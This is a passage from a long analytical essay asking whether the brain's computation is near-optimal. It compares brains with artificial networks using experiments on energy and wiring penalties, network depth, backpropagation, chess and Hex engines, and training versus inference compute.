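Cannell argues that if evolution brought the brain's hardware close to its limit, it probably did the same for the brain's methods, because it refined connections and learning rules for as long as it refined neurons and synapses. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware, and also supports it with the success of deep learning. It has some force, but it applies only to methods that neurons could run. More time to evolve would bring the brain nearer to W_L, the least work possible within its limits, but not to W₀, the least work possible without them.

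His argument about depth has a more serious problem. For some tasks, such as computing running totals, finishing in the fewest steps takes more operations overall. So even if the brain recognises objects in almost the fewest steps possible, the pressure to answer quickly might well have led it to use more operations. Evidence that its circuits are as shallow as possible is therefore not evidence that they do little work, and if anything is reason to suspect that they do extra.

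The matrix multiplier example has a similar weakness. The design is an excellent way to multiply by a given matrix, but this doesn't show that the matrix has to be so large or that multiplying by it is the best way to solve the problem.

Levy and Calvert asked how many inputs a cortical neuron should receive before it fires to get the most information from each joule. The best number was about 2,000, close to the 2,500 they worked out from biological data. On this measure neurons are close to the optimum for neurons, but by the same analysis they get about a hundred million times fewer bits per joule than the physical ideal.

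In 2020, Carlsmith's funder, Open Philanthropy, interviewed two physicists who emphasise different sides of the question of how close the brain comes to optimal. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, Wolpert says the brain uses so much energy that we should presume evolution has optimised its energy use. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Both can be right, because Wolpert is talking about what evolution could do with cells and Riedel about what physics allows.

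Another dispute was about the tasks that Cannell leaves out of his claim, such as multiplying large numbers. One reader asked how many other tasks are like multiplication. Cannell replied that such tasks are traditional computer science, and that general AI means doing what the brain does efficiently. The reader objected that this makes the claim true by definition. If someone discovered a program that did everything the brain does with a millionth of the computation, seeing and planning would become traditional computer science too, leaving nothing for AI. Cannell answered that we probably don't live in such a world and that anyone who thinks we do has to prove it. The reader admitted having little evidence that such a program exists.

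Another commenter cited the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and John von Neumann, who achieved far more than most people even though their brains were of ordinary size and energy use, and inferred that they had found better algorithms to run on the same hardware. If so, the amount of work a brain does is a poor measure of what it can achieve. Cannell agreed that people can learn better ways to calculate, but did not agree that von Neumann showed human brains could be orders of magnitude more productive. Exceptional people may also have been born with unusual brains. The examples suggest that better methods are possible above the level of the brain's basic operations, a level Cannell's essay sets aside, but they are little evidence about the operations themselves.

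### Birds and aircraft

Cannell concludes only that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be given ten watts of power, a surface that can shed a limited amount of heat, and a lifetime of about ten billion moments of experience. The comparison of birds with aircraft is a way of asking what happens when those conditions change. The participant who made it described efficiency as a fraction whose denominator is calories for a bird and hours for an airline passenger.

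Cannell's figures support the comparison on energy. In 2022 he estimated that a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network. Each copy would use about a kilowatt, a hundred times what a brain uses, but that power would cost only about $2,000 a year. A participant in the prize thread calculated that even a machine using a thousand times as much power as a brain would have an electricity bill below the local minimum wage. Cannell accepted that energy would probably not hold back the first such machines but pointed out that it matters at scale. The world generates less than five terawatts of electricity, enough for 250 million machines that use 20 kilowatts each.

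Using more electricity speeds up a computation only when the algorithm allows it, whereas an aircraft designer can trade fuel for speed fairly directly. Cannell's thousand chips run a thousand copies at about the speed of a person, but he doubted that they could run one copy a thousand times faster, because the chips spend so much of their time fetching data.

The analogy also supports less than people sometimes infer from it. Aircraft use more energy than birds, and in return they fly faster and carry more. This suggests that machines could surpass people by using more resources than any animal could. It is no reason to lower an estimate of the computation needed to match a person, and might even be a reason to raise it.

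A bicycle is a better model for that part of the objection. A cyclist uses about a fifth of the energy a walker does to cover a kilometre with the same legs. Walking may be close to the best method for a body that has to grow all its own parts, but no large animal grows wheels, since blood vessels and nerves could not cross a turning axle. The bicycle removes that limit, so the same trip takes less energy. A long chain of fast steps, which the brain cannot run, could similarly reduce the work that thinking requires.

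Cannell's argument about moving data implies that fast serial machines are at a disadvantage too, at least in tasks that draw on a huge memory at every step. Nobody has measured how much of the brain's work is of this kind.

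## Experiments that impose or remove the brain's limits in artificial networks

The limits on energy, wiring and speed all apply at once in a living brain, and nobody can lift one to see whether the brain would then think differently. Researchers can test a single limit in artificial networks by training two groups on the same task, imposing the limit on only one group, and comparing the methods they learn. If the methods differ, the limit shaped the algorithm. The comparison may also show whether the limited networks perform worse or need more algorithmic work.

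### Charging a network for energy

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and suppresses whatever it predicted correctly, so it mostly passes on what it didn't expect. Neuroscientists who model this usually build the predictions into the network by hand. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) tested whether a need to save energy would produce the predictions without their being built in.

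Ali and colleagues trained a network of 784 units, one for each pixel of a small picture, in which every unit could connect to every other. They showed it ten handwritten digits in numerical order, starting anywhere and returning to 0 after 9. Training could change only the connections between units, and its only goal was to bring the total input to each unit as close to zero as possible. A unit that receives +0.8 from its pixel and −0.8 from other units, for example, has a total of zero and stays silent. They used this total as a stand-in for the energy a brain spends on spikes and on signals across synapses. Each pixel excited its own unit with a fixed strength, so the network could not save energy by ignoring the picture.

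The trained networks learned to predict the next digit. After a run of digits ending in 8, they produced inhibition in the shape of a 9, and their predictions became more accurate as the sequence went on. About 17 units specialised in prediction and about 550 responded to surprises. When Ali and colleagues silenced the prediction units, the network could only inhibit a blurred average of all the digits, and its energy use stopped falling after the second picture. Silencing the same number of other units made little difference. The experiment also worked with colour photographs and 3,072 units, though on average only about two units specialised in prediction.

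This is less surprising than it sounds, because a network has to predict an input to cancel it before it arrives. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their training goal is equivalent to predicting the input. But they did not build in the division of labour between the two kinds of unit.

Some networks were trained for comparison to minimise only their units' output. They produced less output than the others, but their inhibitory connections were so strong that they used more energy in total. Adding a penalty for strong connections brought the total down to a competitive level, yet these networks still inhibited broadly and did not single out the coming digit. A shortage of energy therefore helps to explain why a brain might predict its input, but prediction is not the only way to meet much the same energy budget.

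Later experiments extended the result. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) gave a network a series of patches from a scene, as an eye would see them, along with a copy of each command to move the eye. Trained only to save energy, the network learned to predict what the eye would see next. To do so, it converted positions relative to the eye into positions in the scene. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) used more realistic neurons that fire spikes.

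Ali and colleagues' networks were trained only to save energy, so the experiment can't show whether the limit made them worse at any other task. It also doesn't show a saving in work on a computer, because the simulation performs 784 × 784 = 614,656 multiplications for every picture, whether the units are active or silent. In a brain, the same method would reduce the work as Carlsmith counts it, because a silent neuron sends no spikes across its synapses. This fits the earlier point that scarce energy favours algorithms with fewer operations.

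### Charging a network for wire

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues gave each unit of a network a position in a virtual space and made long connections harder to build. Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023) reports that when they trained the network on a simplified maze task, it developed two features that animal brains also have: hubs, which are highly connected units that pass information across the network, and single units that respond to a mixture of things, such as the goal and the next choice.

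Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, a study from the same group, used the method on a larger scale. They placed 100 units in a box five units long, five wide and four high, and trained the network to minimise

task error + γ × the sum of (strength × length × communicability) over all connections.

Communicability measures how easily signals can spread between two units by any route, and γ sets how much the wiring penalty counts relative to the task. If communicability is equal, a connection of strength 0.5 and length 4 adds the same penalty as one of strength 2 and length 1. In the comparison networks, the penalty depended only on connection strength.

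In the task, a goal appeared in one corner of a small grid for 20 time steps and then vanished. Ten steps later, the network saw two possible moves and had to pick the one that led closer to the goal. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks in each group while gradually raising γ. Both groups became modular, meaning that their units formed clusters with many connections within them and few between them. The networks with a wiring penalty became more modular and concentrated their strength in a few short connections. The same differences appeared in spiking networks that learned to recognise spoken digits.

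Sheeran and colleagues present networks that reached more than 90 per cent accuracy, so it is hard to tell from their study how much the limit impaired performance. A limit that caused many networks to fail would look harmless among those that succeeded. *Paying the Price for Reach* varied the penalty and the number of units in networks that learned a foraging task, and all of them reached high accuracy. Networks of 100 units or more responded differently to strong penalties than networks of 50 did.

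*Growing Brains* (2023) comes closest to measuring the effect on work. It compares networks penalized for long connections with networks penalized only for strong ones on 20 simple cognitive tasks, and plots accuracy against the number of connections that remain. The two curves are similar, so for these tasks the wiring limit changed where the connections ran but had little effect on how many the network needed. It would also have little effect on the work done by a machine that skips missing connections, because that work is proportional to the number that remain. If the brain's tasks were all like these, wiring limits would create little difference between W_L and W₀.

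Imposing a brain's limits on an artificial network can even improve its performance. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues used measurements of nearly 12,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse, including each neuron's position, its connections and when it was active. They built eleven kinds of network with different combinations of these features and trained each kind 20 times on three decision tasks. The two kinds with every feature averaged between 87 and 99 per cent correct, while several of the others stayed near chance on two of the tasks.

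Most of the gain came from the starting weights, which Shakiba and colleagues derived from the mouse neurons' activity, and less came from the limit itself. Placing units where the real neurons are, instead of on a regular grid, gave a smaller gain, and the effect of the communication penalty varied from task to task. One of the tasks on which ordinary networks stayed near chance requires only responding to one signal and holding back for another. Networks that fail at this are a weak baseline, and better training might have closed much of the gap.

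These experiments support the objection's second premise, that the brain's limits influence which algorithms it uses. None showed that lifting a limit let a network do the same task with less work. The better evidence that this can happen comes from adding serial depth.

### A humanoid with more layers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and observing the results. Its networks usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper networks to control simulated bodies and robot arms. The program received no demonstrations and no reward for making progress. It explored and learned to judge which actions tend to lead to which later states.

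Wang and colleagues enlarged networks both by adding layers and by widening existing ones. On three tasks, a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed every four-layer network, even the widest, which had 2,048 units per layer. (Liu and colleagues, who plot the same comparison, give the largest width as 4,096.) The advantage was greatest for a humanoid body, whose state takes 268 numbers to describe.

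The deeper network also does far less work. Joining two layers of 2,048 units takes 2,048² ≈ 4.2 million connections, while joining two layers of 256 takes 65,536. Excluding connections to the input and output, the eight narrow layers have a thirty-second as many connections as the four wide ones, so each decision takes about a thirty-second as many multiplications. W(d) seems to fall steeply as d rises from four to eight, which extends the exchange seen earlier in problems with known algorithms, such as route planning, to a learned skill.

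A brain has time to run eight layers, however, because at ten milliseconds a layer they would take 80 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues also trained networks too deep for a brain to run in time, and these did things that the shallower networks did not.

| Layers | Connections if each layer has 256 units | Time at 10 ms a layer | Behaviour of the humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 million | 0.04 s | Falls, or throws itself at the target |
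| 16 | 1 million | 0.16 s | Walks upright to the target |
| 64 | 4.2 million | 0.64 s | Collapses at a wall that blocks the way |
| 256 | 16.8 million | 2.6 s | Vaults over the wall |

A body that took 2.6 seconds to react to a change in its balance would fall over long before it reached the wall. By this count, the 256-layer network does as much work as the four-layer network of width 2,048, so it is an example of a machine achieving more with the same work. But the two networks were not compared on the maze with the wall, and people can also get over walls.

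Depth changed how the agents solved tasks as well as how well they scored. In a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal, the four-layer network rated positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the walls, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the path through the maze. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained agents only on trips of up to three units and tested them on trips of up to six. The four-layer agents reached only the easiest of the new goals, while the 64-layer agents sometimes reached the hardest, apparently by joining short trips together.

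Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks perform better only because they explore better and so collect better experience. They let one network explore and trained a deep and a shallow learner on the same data it collected. When the explorer was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the explorer was shallow, both did badly. So depth helped the network use its experience, but only when the experience was good enough.

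Extra layers did not always help. With temporal-difference methods, a different family of learning methods, performance stopped improving at four layers and sometimes fell beyond that. Four layers also often did best when the networks learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring. Training became unstable at 1,024 layers, so Wang and colleagues used that many only in the part that judges actions and kept the part that chooses them at 512.

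### One long answer or many short ones

A language model can use more computation on a question by writing a longer chain of thought, or by answering several times independently and choosing the most common answer (majority voting). With 16,000 tokens, for example, it can write one long solution or sixteen solutions of 1,000 tokens each. In a model with 96 layers, the long solution runs through about 1.5 million layers in sequence, and each short one runs through 96,000.

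Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025) trained a model to control the length of its reasoning, so that longer reasoning can be compared with voting among several answers at equal budgets. Liu and colleagues report that longer reasoning consistently did better than voting on four sets of mathematics problems, which ranged from school competitions to olympiad level. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar pattern on doctoral-level science questions, where accuracy kept rising with longer reasoning until the model reached its text limit, while voting levelled off.

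Equal numbers of tokens are only roughly equal work. A transformer computes each new token using all the text before it, so one long solution takes more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens. Majority voting is also a poor way to use parallel computation. The model can't use a discovery from one of the sixteen attempts in another, and if it usually makes the same mistake, the vote selects the wrong answer. A better parallel method might do as well as the long chain.

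The comparison suggests that depth helps in mathematics, but people can also use depth on this kind of task. A student in an exam works through one solution instead of making sixteen quick guesses. At ten milliseconds a layer, the chain of 1.5 million layers would take just over four hours, but running the steps slowly would not increase the total work.

Other experiments increase the number of steps without isolating the effect of depth. Liu and colleagues cite a program for the board game Hex that, at any level of training, plays better when it examines more positions before a move. But examining more positions also increases the total work, and a program can examine many of them at once rather than one after another.

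Diffusion models work by removing noise in repeated rounds, and extra rounds soon stop helping. In the results that Liu and colleagues collect, picture quality levels off at about 300 rounds, and a diffusion language model does about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. Models that estimate distances in a picture gain little between five rounds and 100. After further training to shorten the process, one to four rounds can be enough. So a model's use of many steps doesn't show that the task requires them.

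### Running the same layers again

A network can also gain depth by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without writing any text. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 3.5 billion weights this way. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs as many times as the user chooses, and two more layers produce the next token. With 32 repetitions, the signal passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. More repetitions improved its results on mathematics, while results on easier questions stopped improving after fewer repetitions.

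Each repetition takes as much arithmetic as a new set of layers would. At its highest settings, Geiping's model used as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. Repeating layers reduces the memory a machine needs, which also reduces some data movement, but it does not in itself reduce computation.

Two much smaller systems seemed to do better. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, has 27 million weights. It takes its design from the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, and it revises its answer several times. It solved about 40 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, measured 32 per cent on a set it keeps private.

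ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which of them mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size scored within about five percentage points of the two brain-inspired modules, so their resemblance to a brain contributed very little. Revising the answer contributed most, especially during training. A single revision raised the score by 13 points compared with none.

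Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design further in her Tiny Recursive Model (2025), which has two layers and 7 million weights. It solved about 45 per cent of the same public puzzles. It also solved 87 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55 per cent for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. When she used four layers and fewer repetitions, the Sudoku score fell to about 80 per cent. She trained the model on only about a thousand Sudokus, and a network with more weights can more easily memorise such a small set without learning a general method.

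The tiny model resembles the small, fast serial processor that the commenter on Cannell's essay proposed. At two bytes per weight it takes up 14 megabytes, which a modern chip can keep near its arithmetic units, so the model can repeat its computation many times in sequence without fetching anything from distant memory. But each version does only one narrow task, so the one that solves Sudokus cannot solve the coloured grids, and neither can read a sentence.

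### Learning by backpropagation

All these networks learned by backpropagation, which the brain may be unable to use. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3, then multiplies the resulting 6 by a second weight of 0.5, giving an output of 3. The right answer was 2, so the output is too high by 1. Raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the middle value by 0.02 and the output by 0.01. The effect of the first weight on the output is therefore the input times the second weight, or 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the rule for correcting the first weight has to include the second weight.

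When a computer adjusts one weight in an artificial network, it can read a weight further along the path from memory. A synapse has no known way to read the strength of another synapse further along the path, and a nerve fibre normally carries spikes in only one direction. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

Backpropagation calculates how every weight in a network affects the error with one run forwards and one backwards, which together take about as much work as three forward runs. A learner without it could change each weight slightly in turn and check whether the error fell, but with a million weights this would take a million runs for a single round of corrections. If brains had to learn by trial changes, machines would need far less computation than brains to learn the same thing.

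Brains probably have a better way to learn than making trial changes. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections, which removed the need to copy the strengths of the forward connections. The network still learned, because its forward weights gradually adjusted until the random signals became useful. This method works well for small problems. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, using networks that did not share weights between positions in the image. Networks trained with random feedback gave the wrong first answer for 93 per cent of the photographs, compared with 71 per cent for those trained with backpropagation. Networks trained with target propagation, another biologically plausible method, which sends each layer a desired pattern of activity, were wrong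 for 98 per cent or more.

A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues let the backward connections learn to match the forward ones, using the activity of the neurons at either end. Networks trained this way did nearly as well on ImageNet as those trained with backpropagation. In 2020, Julien Launay and colleagues used fixed random feedback on a wider range of tasks and came close to backpropagation on several of them, though a language model still did worse.

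These results do not show whether backpropagation lies outside the brain's limits. Biologists have not found the mechanism that Akrout and colleagues used, but it needs only information that a synapse could plausibly get. If brains do something similar, backpropagation gives machines little advantage. If not, brains may use a better rule than any on this list, since people learn many things from far fewer examples than networks do.

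### One set of weights for every position

A network that recognises pictures usually detects the same features everywhere in the picture. Engineers arrange this by applying one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A filter that covers three by three pixels has nine weights. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 positions, so a network with separate weights for each position would need about 450,000 weights.

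The brain has no known way to share weights between neurons. A neuron that responds to the upper left of the visual field and one that responds to the lower right have separate synapses, and a change in one neuron's synapses does not carry over to the other's. Cannell concedes that weight sharing is an advantage of artificial networks. People can partly make up for its absence by moving their eyes, which brings different parts of a scene to the same neurons.

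Weight sharing does not change the number of multiplications in a forward pass. Nine multiplications at each of 50,000 positions come to about 450,000 whether the weights are shared or not. Sharing does save memory and the energy used to fetch weights. It also reduces the number of training examples needed, because a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. Without sharing, the network needs examples of edges in every part of the picture. In Bartunov's tests, a network with shared weights that learned by backpropagation misclassified 64 per cent of the photographs, seven points fewer than the one without them. Both scores were poor for their time, as Bartunov's networks were simpler than the best. Weight sharing is a reason to lower estimates of training compute, but not estimates of the FLOP/s needed to run a finished system.

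### Copying what another machine has learned

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for computation that cannot outlive its hardware. A brain's synaptic strengths suit the irregularities of the particular neurons they connect and would be useless in another brain, so when a person dies, whatever they learned but did not teach to others is lost. Digital computers are built to run the same program identically, so a trained network can move to new hardware or run on thousands of machines at once. Hinton pointed out that making every component behave this reliably takes more power than tolerating its irregularities.

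Copies of a network can also learn together. A thousand copies can each train on different examples, average the weight changes computed from them, and all apply the average, so that every copy benefits from all the examples. People have to teach one another in words. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, dictating a trillion 16-bit weights, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, would take about 50,000 years. However, a pupil who already knows most of what the teacher knows needs far less than a complete list.

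The thousand copies save time by learning together, but they still do a thousand times as much work as one. The saving in work comes later, when the company copies the finished network without training it again. If training takes a thousand times as much computation as a copy will use in its working life, it makes up nearly all the computation for a single copy, but spread over a million copies it adds only 0.1 per cent to each. Every human brain, by contrast, has to do its own learning. Copying is a certain advantage, unlike the other two, because engineers use it every day, but it also leaves the work of each act of thinking unchanged.

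### From a hundred units to a brain

The brain's limits may not constrain a small network. In Sheeran and colleagues' network, 10,000 connections are enough to link all 100 units to one another, whereas each neuron in the human cortex can reach only a tiny fraction of the others. A penalty that rearranges the small network without reducing its accuracy might make some useful methods impossible in a large one. Networks with 50 and 100 units responded differently in *Paying the Price for Reach*, which is modest evidence that size matters.

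Failures are also hard to interpret. When a four-layer network can't control a humanoid, this shows only that one training method didn't find good weights for it, and better weights may exist. The networks of Wang and colleagues gained from depth under one learning method but not under others, so their results depend on how a network learns as well as on what its layers could compute. For the same reason, the thirty-two-fold reduction in work was measured between two trained networks, not between the best possible ones.

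Even a reliable saving on one task may barely reduce the total work of a general system. Suppose controlling the body takes a tenth of the brain's work, and a deeper algorithm does it with 1/32 of the operations. The brain's total would fall by less than 10 per cent. Halving the total would require savings in parts that make up at least half of the work, but the tasks in these experiments, apart from the written mathematics and science questions, are mazes, digits, puzzles and simple choices.

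## Machines and people compared on the same tasks

Experiments on small networks can't show how much work a general system needs, but some larger systems do the same tasks as people. If the fixed-workload assumption is right, a machine should match a person at a task only when it does about as much work on the task as the person's brain does. Chess is a good test because players have numerical ratings and engineers can count the operations their programs perform.

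### Positions and operations in chess

Around 1940, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters typically mentioned a few dozen positions and rarely more than a hundred. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish, a conventional engine, examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, examined 80,000 a second but beat Stockfish without losing a game.

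A count of positions ignores how much work each one takes. AlphaZero runs a neural network on every position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives a figure of about 1.8 billion operations for each run. Stockfish divided its positions among 64 threads, so each thread handled about 1.1 million a second. On a processor with 2.5 billion clock ticks a second, each position gets about 2,300 ticks, enough for a few thousand simple operations. Deep Blue's chips could recognise about 8,000 features of a position, which suggests a similar figure. For a grandmaster, the table's figure is Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

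| Player | Positions in three minutes | Operations per position | Operations in three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Stockfish, 2017 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Stockfish examined almost 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero did several hundred times as much work. Deep Blue and Kasparov are the closest match in strength, since Deep Blue won by only 3.5 points to 2.5. By this estimate, Kasparov's brain did about 500 times as much work as Deep Blue.

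That ratio is very rough, because the machines' operations are mostly simpler than a FLOP and nobody knows what share of a player's brain works on chess. If the share were one part in 500, Kasparov and Deep Blue would have done equal work. Evolution also had no reason to prepare the brain for chess, so Cannell could accept the result without changing his view of seeing or moving. The comparison between machines is more reliable, and it shows that one program can do several hundred times as much work as another when both play at or above the level of the best people.

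The newest chess engines also differ widely in how much computation they use. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, saved a lost position by building a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break. Their largest network evaluated the position as a probable draw in a single run of 12.8 billion operations. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the game as won. At one operation per position, Stockfish would have done nearly as much work as the network, and at a few thousand operations per position, thousands of times more. However, Monroe and Chalmers chose the example to show their network's strengths. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was still ahead on one rating list in April 2026, with 3,652 points to Leela's 3,444. *Chessformer* (Monroe,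 Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the network added more than 100 points to Leela's rating and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish.

### Chess without search

A chess program can also play without search, the step-by-step examination of possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to estimate the chance of winning after a given move (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). The network has 270 million weights in 16 layers. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

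Monroe and Chalmers estimate that the model uses 427 billion operations per move, assuming 20 legal moves. Their figure equals 270 million weights × 79 tokens × 20 moves, so they seem to count each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Counting them separately gives about 850 billion FLOP, which a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in less than a thousandth of a second.

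The network can play with this little computation because the chess program Stockfish did the searching in advance. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate 15.3 billion moves for about 50 milliseconds each, which would take a single copy 24 years. The network learned to approximate those evaluations. Memorising them would not have been enough, because almost every game soon reaches positions that no one has recorded.

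The network's rating depends on whether it plays people or programs. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. In games of a few minutes on Lichess, the network reached 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on and sometimes save, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs take more advantage of the network's occasional blunders. The blog post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* notes that the higher rating rests on about 150 games against people who had chosen to challenge a bot. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because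 nobody has tested one at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

When the network gave each of its five best moves a more than 99 per cent chance of winning, it sometimes played aimlessly instead of finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore used Stockfish to choose among those moves if Stockfish also rated them all as winning.

The result still shows that a computation can play very good chess with few enough serial steps for a brain to complete in the time of a glance. At ten milliseconds a layer, 16 layers take 160 milliseconds, about as long as people need to tell photographs of animals from other photographs. Ruoss and colleagues also compared smaller networks with equal numbers of weights but different depths. Those with four layers solved about 40 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, those with eight solved 80 per cent, and those with 16 or 32 did little better.

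It may do so partly by looking ahead inside its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's 15-layer network and found signs that it represents later moves while choosing the next one. Adding an explicit search still helps a lot. In DeepMind's tournament, one of Leela's networks scored 2,292 when it chose moves in a single run and 2,858 when it searched with 400 simulations a move. The search added 566 points but required roughly 400 times as much work.

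Better design can reduce the work without any search. Monroe and Chalmers's network solved the same 93.5 per cent of puzzles as DeepMind's with about a thirtieth of the operations, and it scored slightly higher in games. (A later version of the DeepMind paper raises its network's puzzle score to 95.4 per cent.) Much of the improvement came from how the network represents the board. DeepMind's network treats the squares as a line of text, which puts opposite corners far apart, although a bishop can cross between them in a single move. Monroe and Chalmers's network learns a separate relation for every pair of squares.

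However, equal scores on one test don't guarantee equal ability. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of a chess network only on puzzles. It improved at puzzles more than any other copy in their experiment, but its rating in actual games fell by about 260 Elo points.

### Exchanging training for work during play

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far training can replace computation during play in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He compared them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and let saved copies of his networks search between one and 512 positions a move.

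On the largest board, a player given ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much computation during play to be just as strong. A hundred times as much training would reduce that computation by a factor of about 225, unless the player first reached the minimum of searching a single position.

Whether the exchange saves work overall depends on how many moves the system plays. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses Jones's data, gives about 4.1 million FLOP per position for one of his networks, so searching 64 positions takes 264 million. If that network took 10¹⁵ FLOP to train, training it for ten times as long would add 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and save 246 million on each move, so it would reduce total work only after about 37 million moves.

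Jones was surprised that computation during play and computation in training could replace each other so easily, because he had expected that much less would be needed during play. He later decided that the key difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. He also found that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two games in three. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won, though Jones says this may be a coincidence.

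The exchange rate between work done beforehand and work done at the time may be specific to Hex. Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros studied Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), and strength in those games grew much more slowly with training than in Jones's data. But if any such exchange is possible, the same task can be done with different combinations of the two kinds of work, so it has no single workload. For example, a grandmaster who considers only a hundred positions has also prepared for many years.

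### A lifetime of thinking and a training run

Language models allow a broader comparison because they can do much of what people do with words. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The research institute Epoch AI gives a range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ for this total in an essay on how tasks differ in difficulty for people and machines. Epoch separately estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 500 times the brain's total, or between 50 and 5,000 times if Epoch's range is right.

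The comparison reverses when a trained model is running. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a leading language model of the time did between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP per token. A person speaks about three words a second, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the brain does about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per word, hundreds or thousands of times more than the model does per token. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers may use 10¹⁶ FLOP, as much as a brain uses in ten seconds. Epoch AI's essay says that current systems use more computation than the brain both in training and when running. By Erdil's figures, the claim about running would hold only for long chains of reasoning or for many conversations added together.

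In training, the gap in energy use is larger. A brain running on 20 watts uses 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak and uses 700 watts. If such chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 240 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 44,000 times as much as the brain, not counting cooling and other equipment.

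Once a model is trained, its energy use is closer to a person's. At three words a second, a person's brain uses about seven joules per word. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak also uses seven joules to do 10¹² FLOP, the upper end of Erdil's range for one token.

### Words, pictures and games

Language models also learn from far more text than a person ever reads or hears. *Brain Efficiency* compares GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with an older person who has read or heard ten billion words. Cannell puts GPT-3's training text at 400 billion tokens and converts this to 100 billion words. A token is usually about three quarters of a word, so 300 billion words is more likely.

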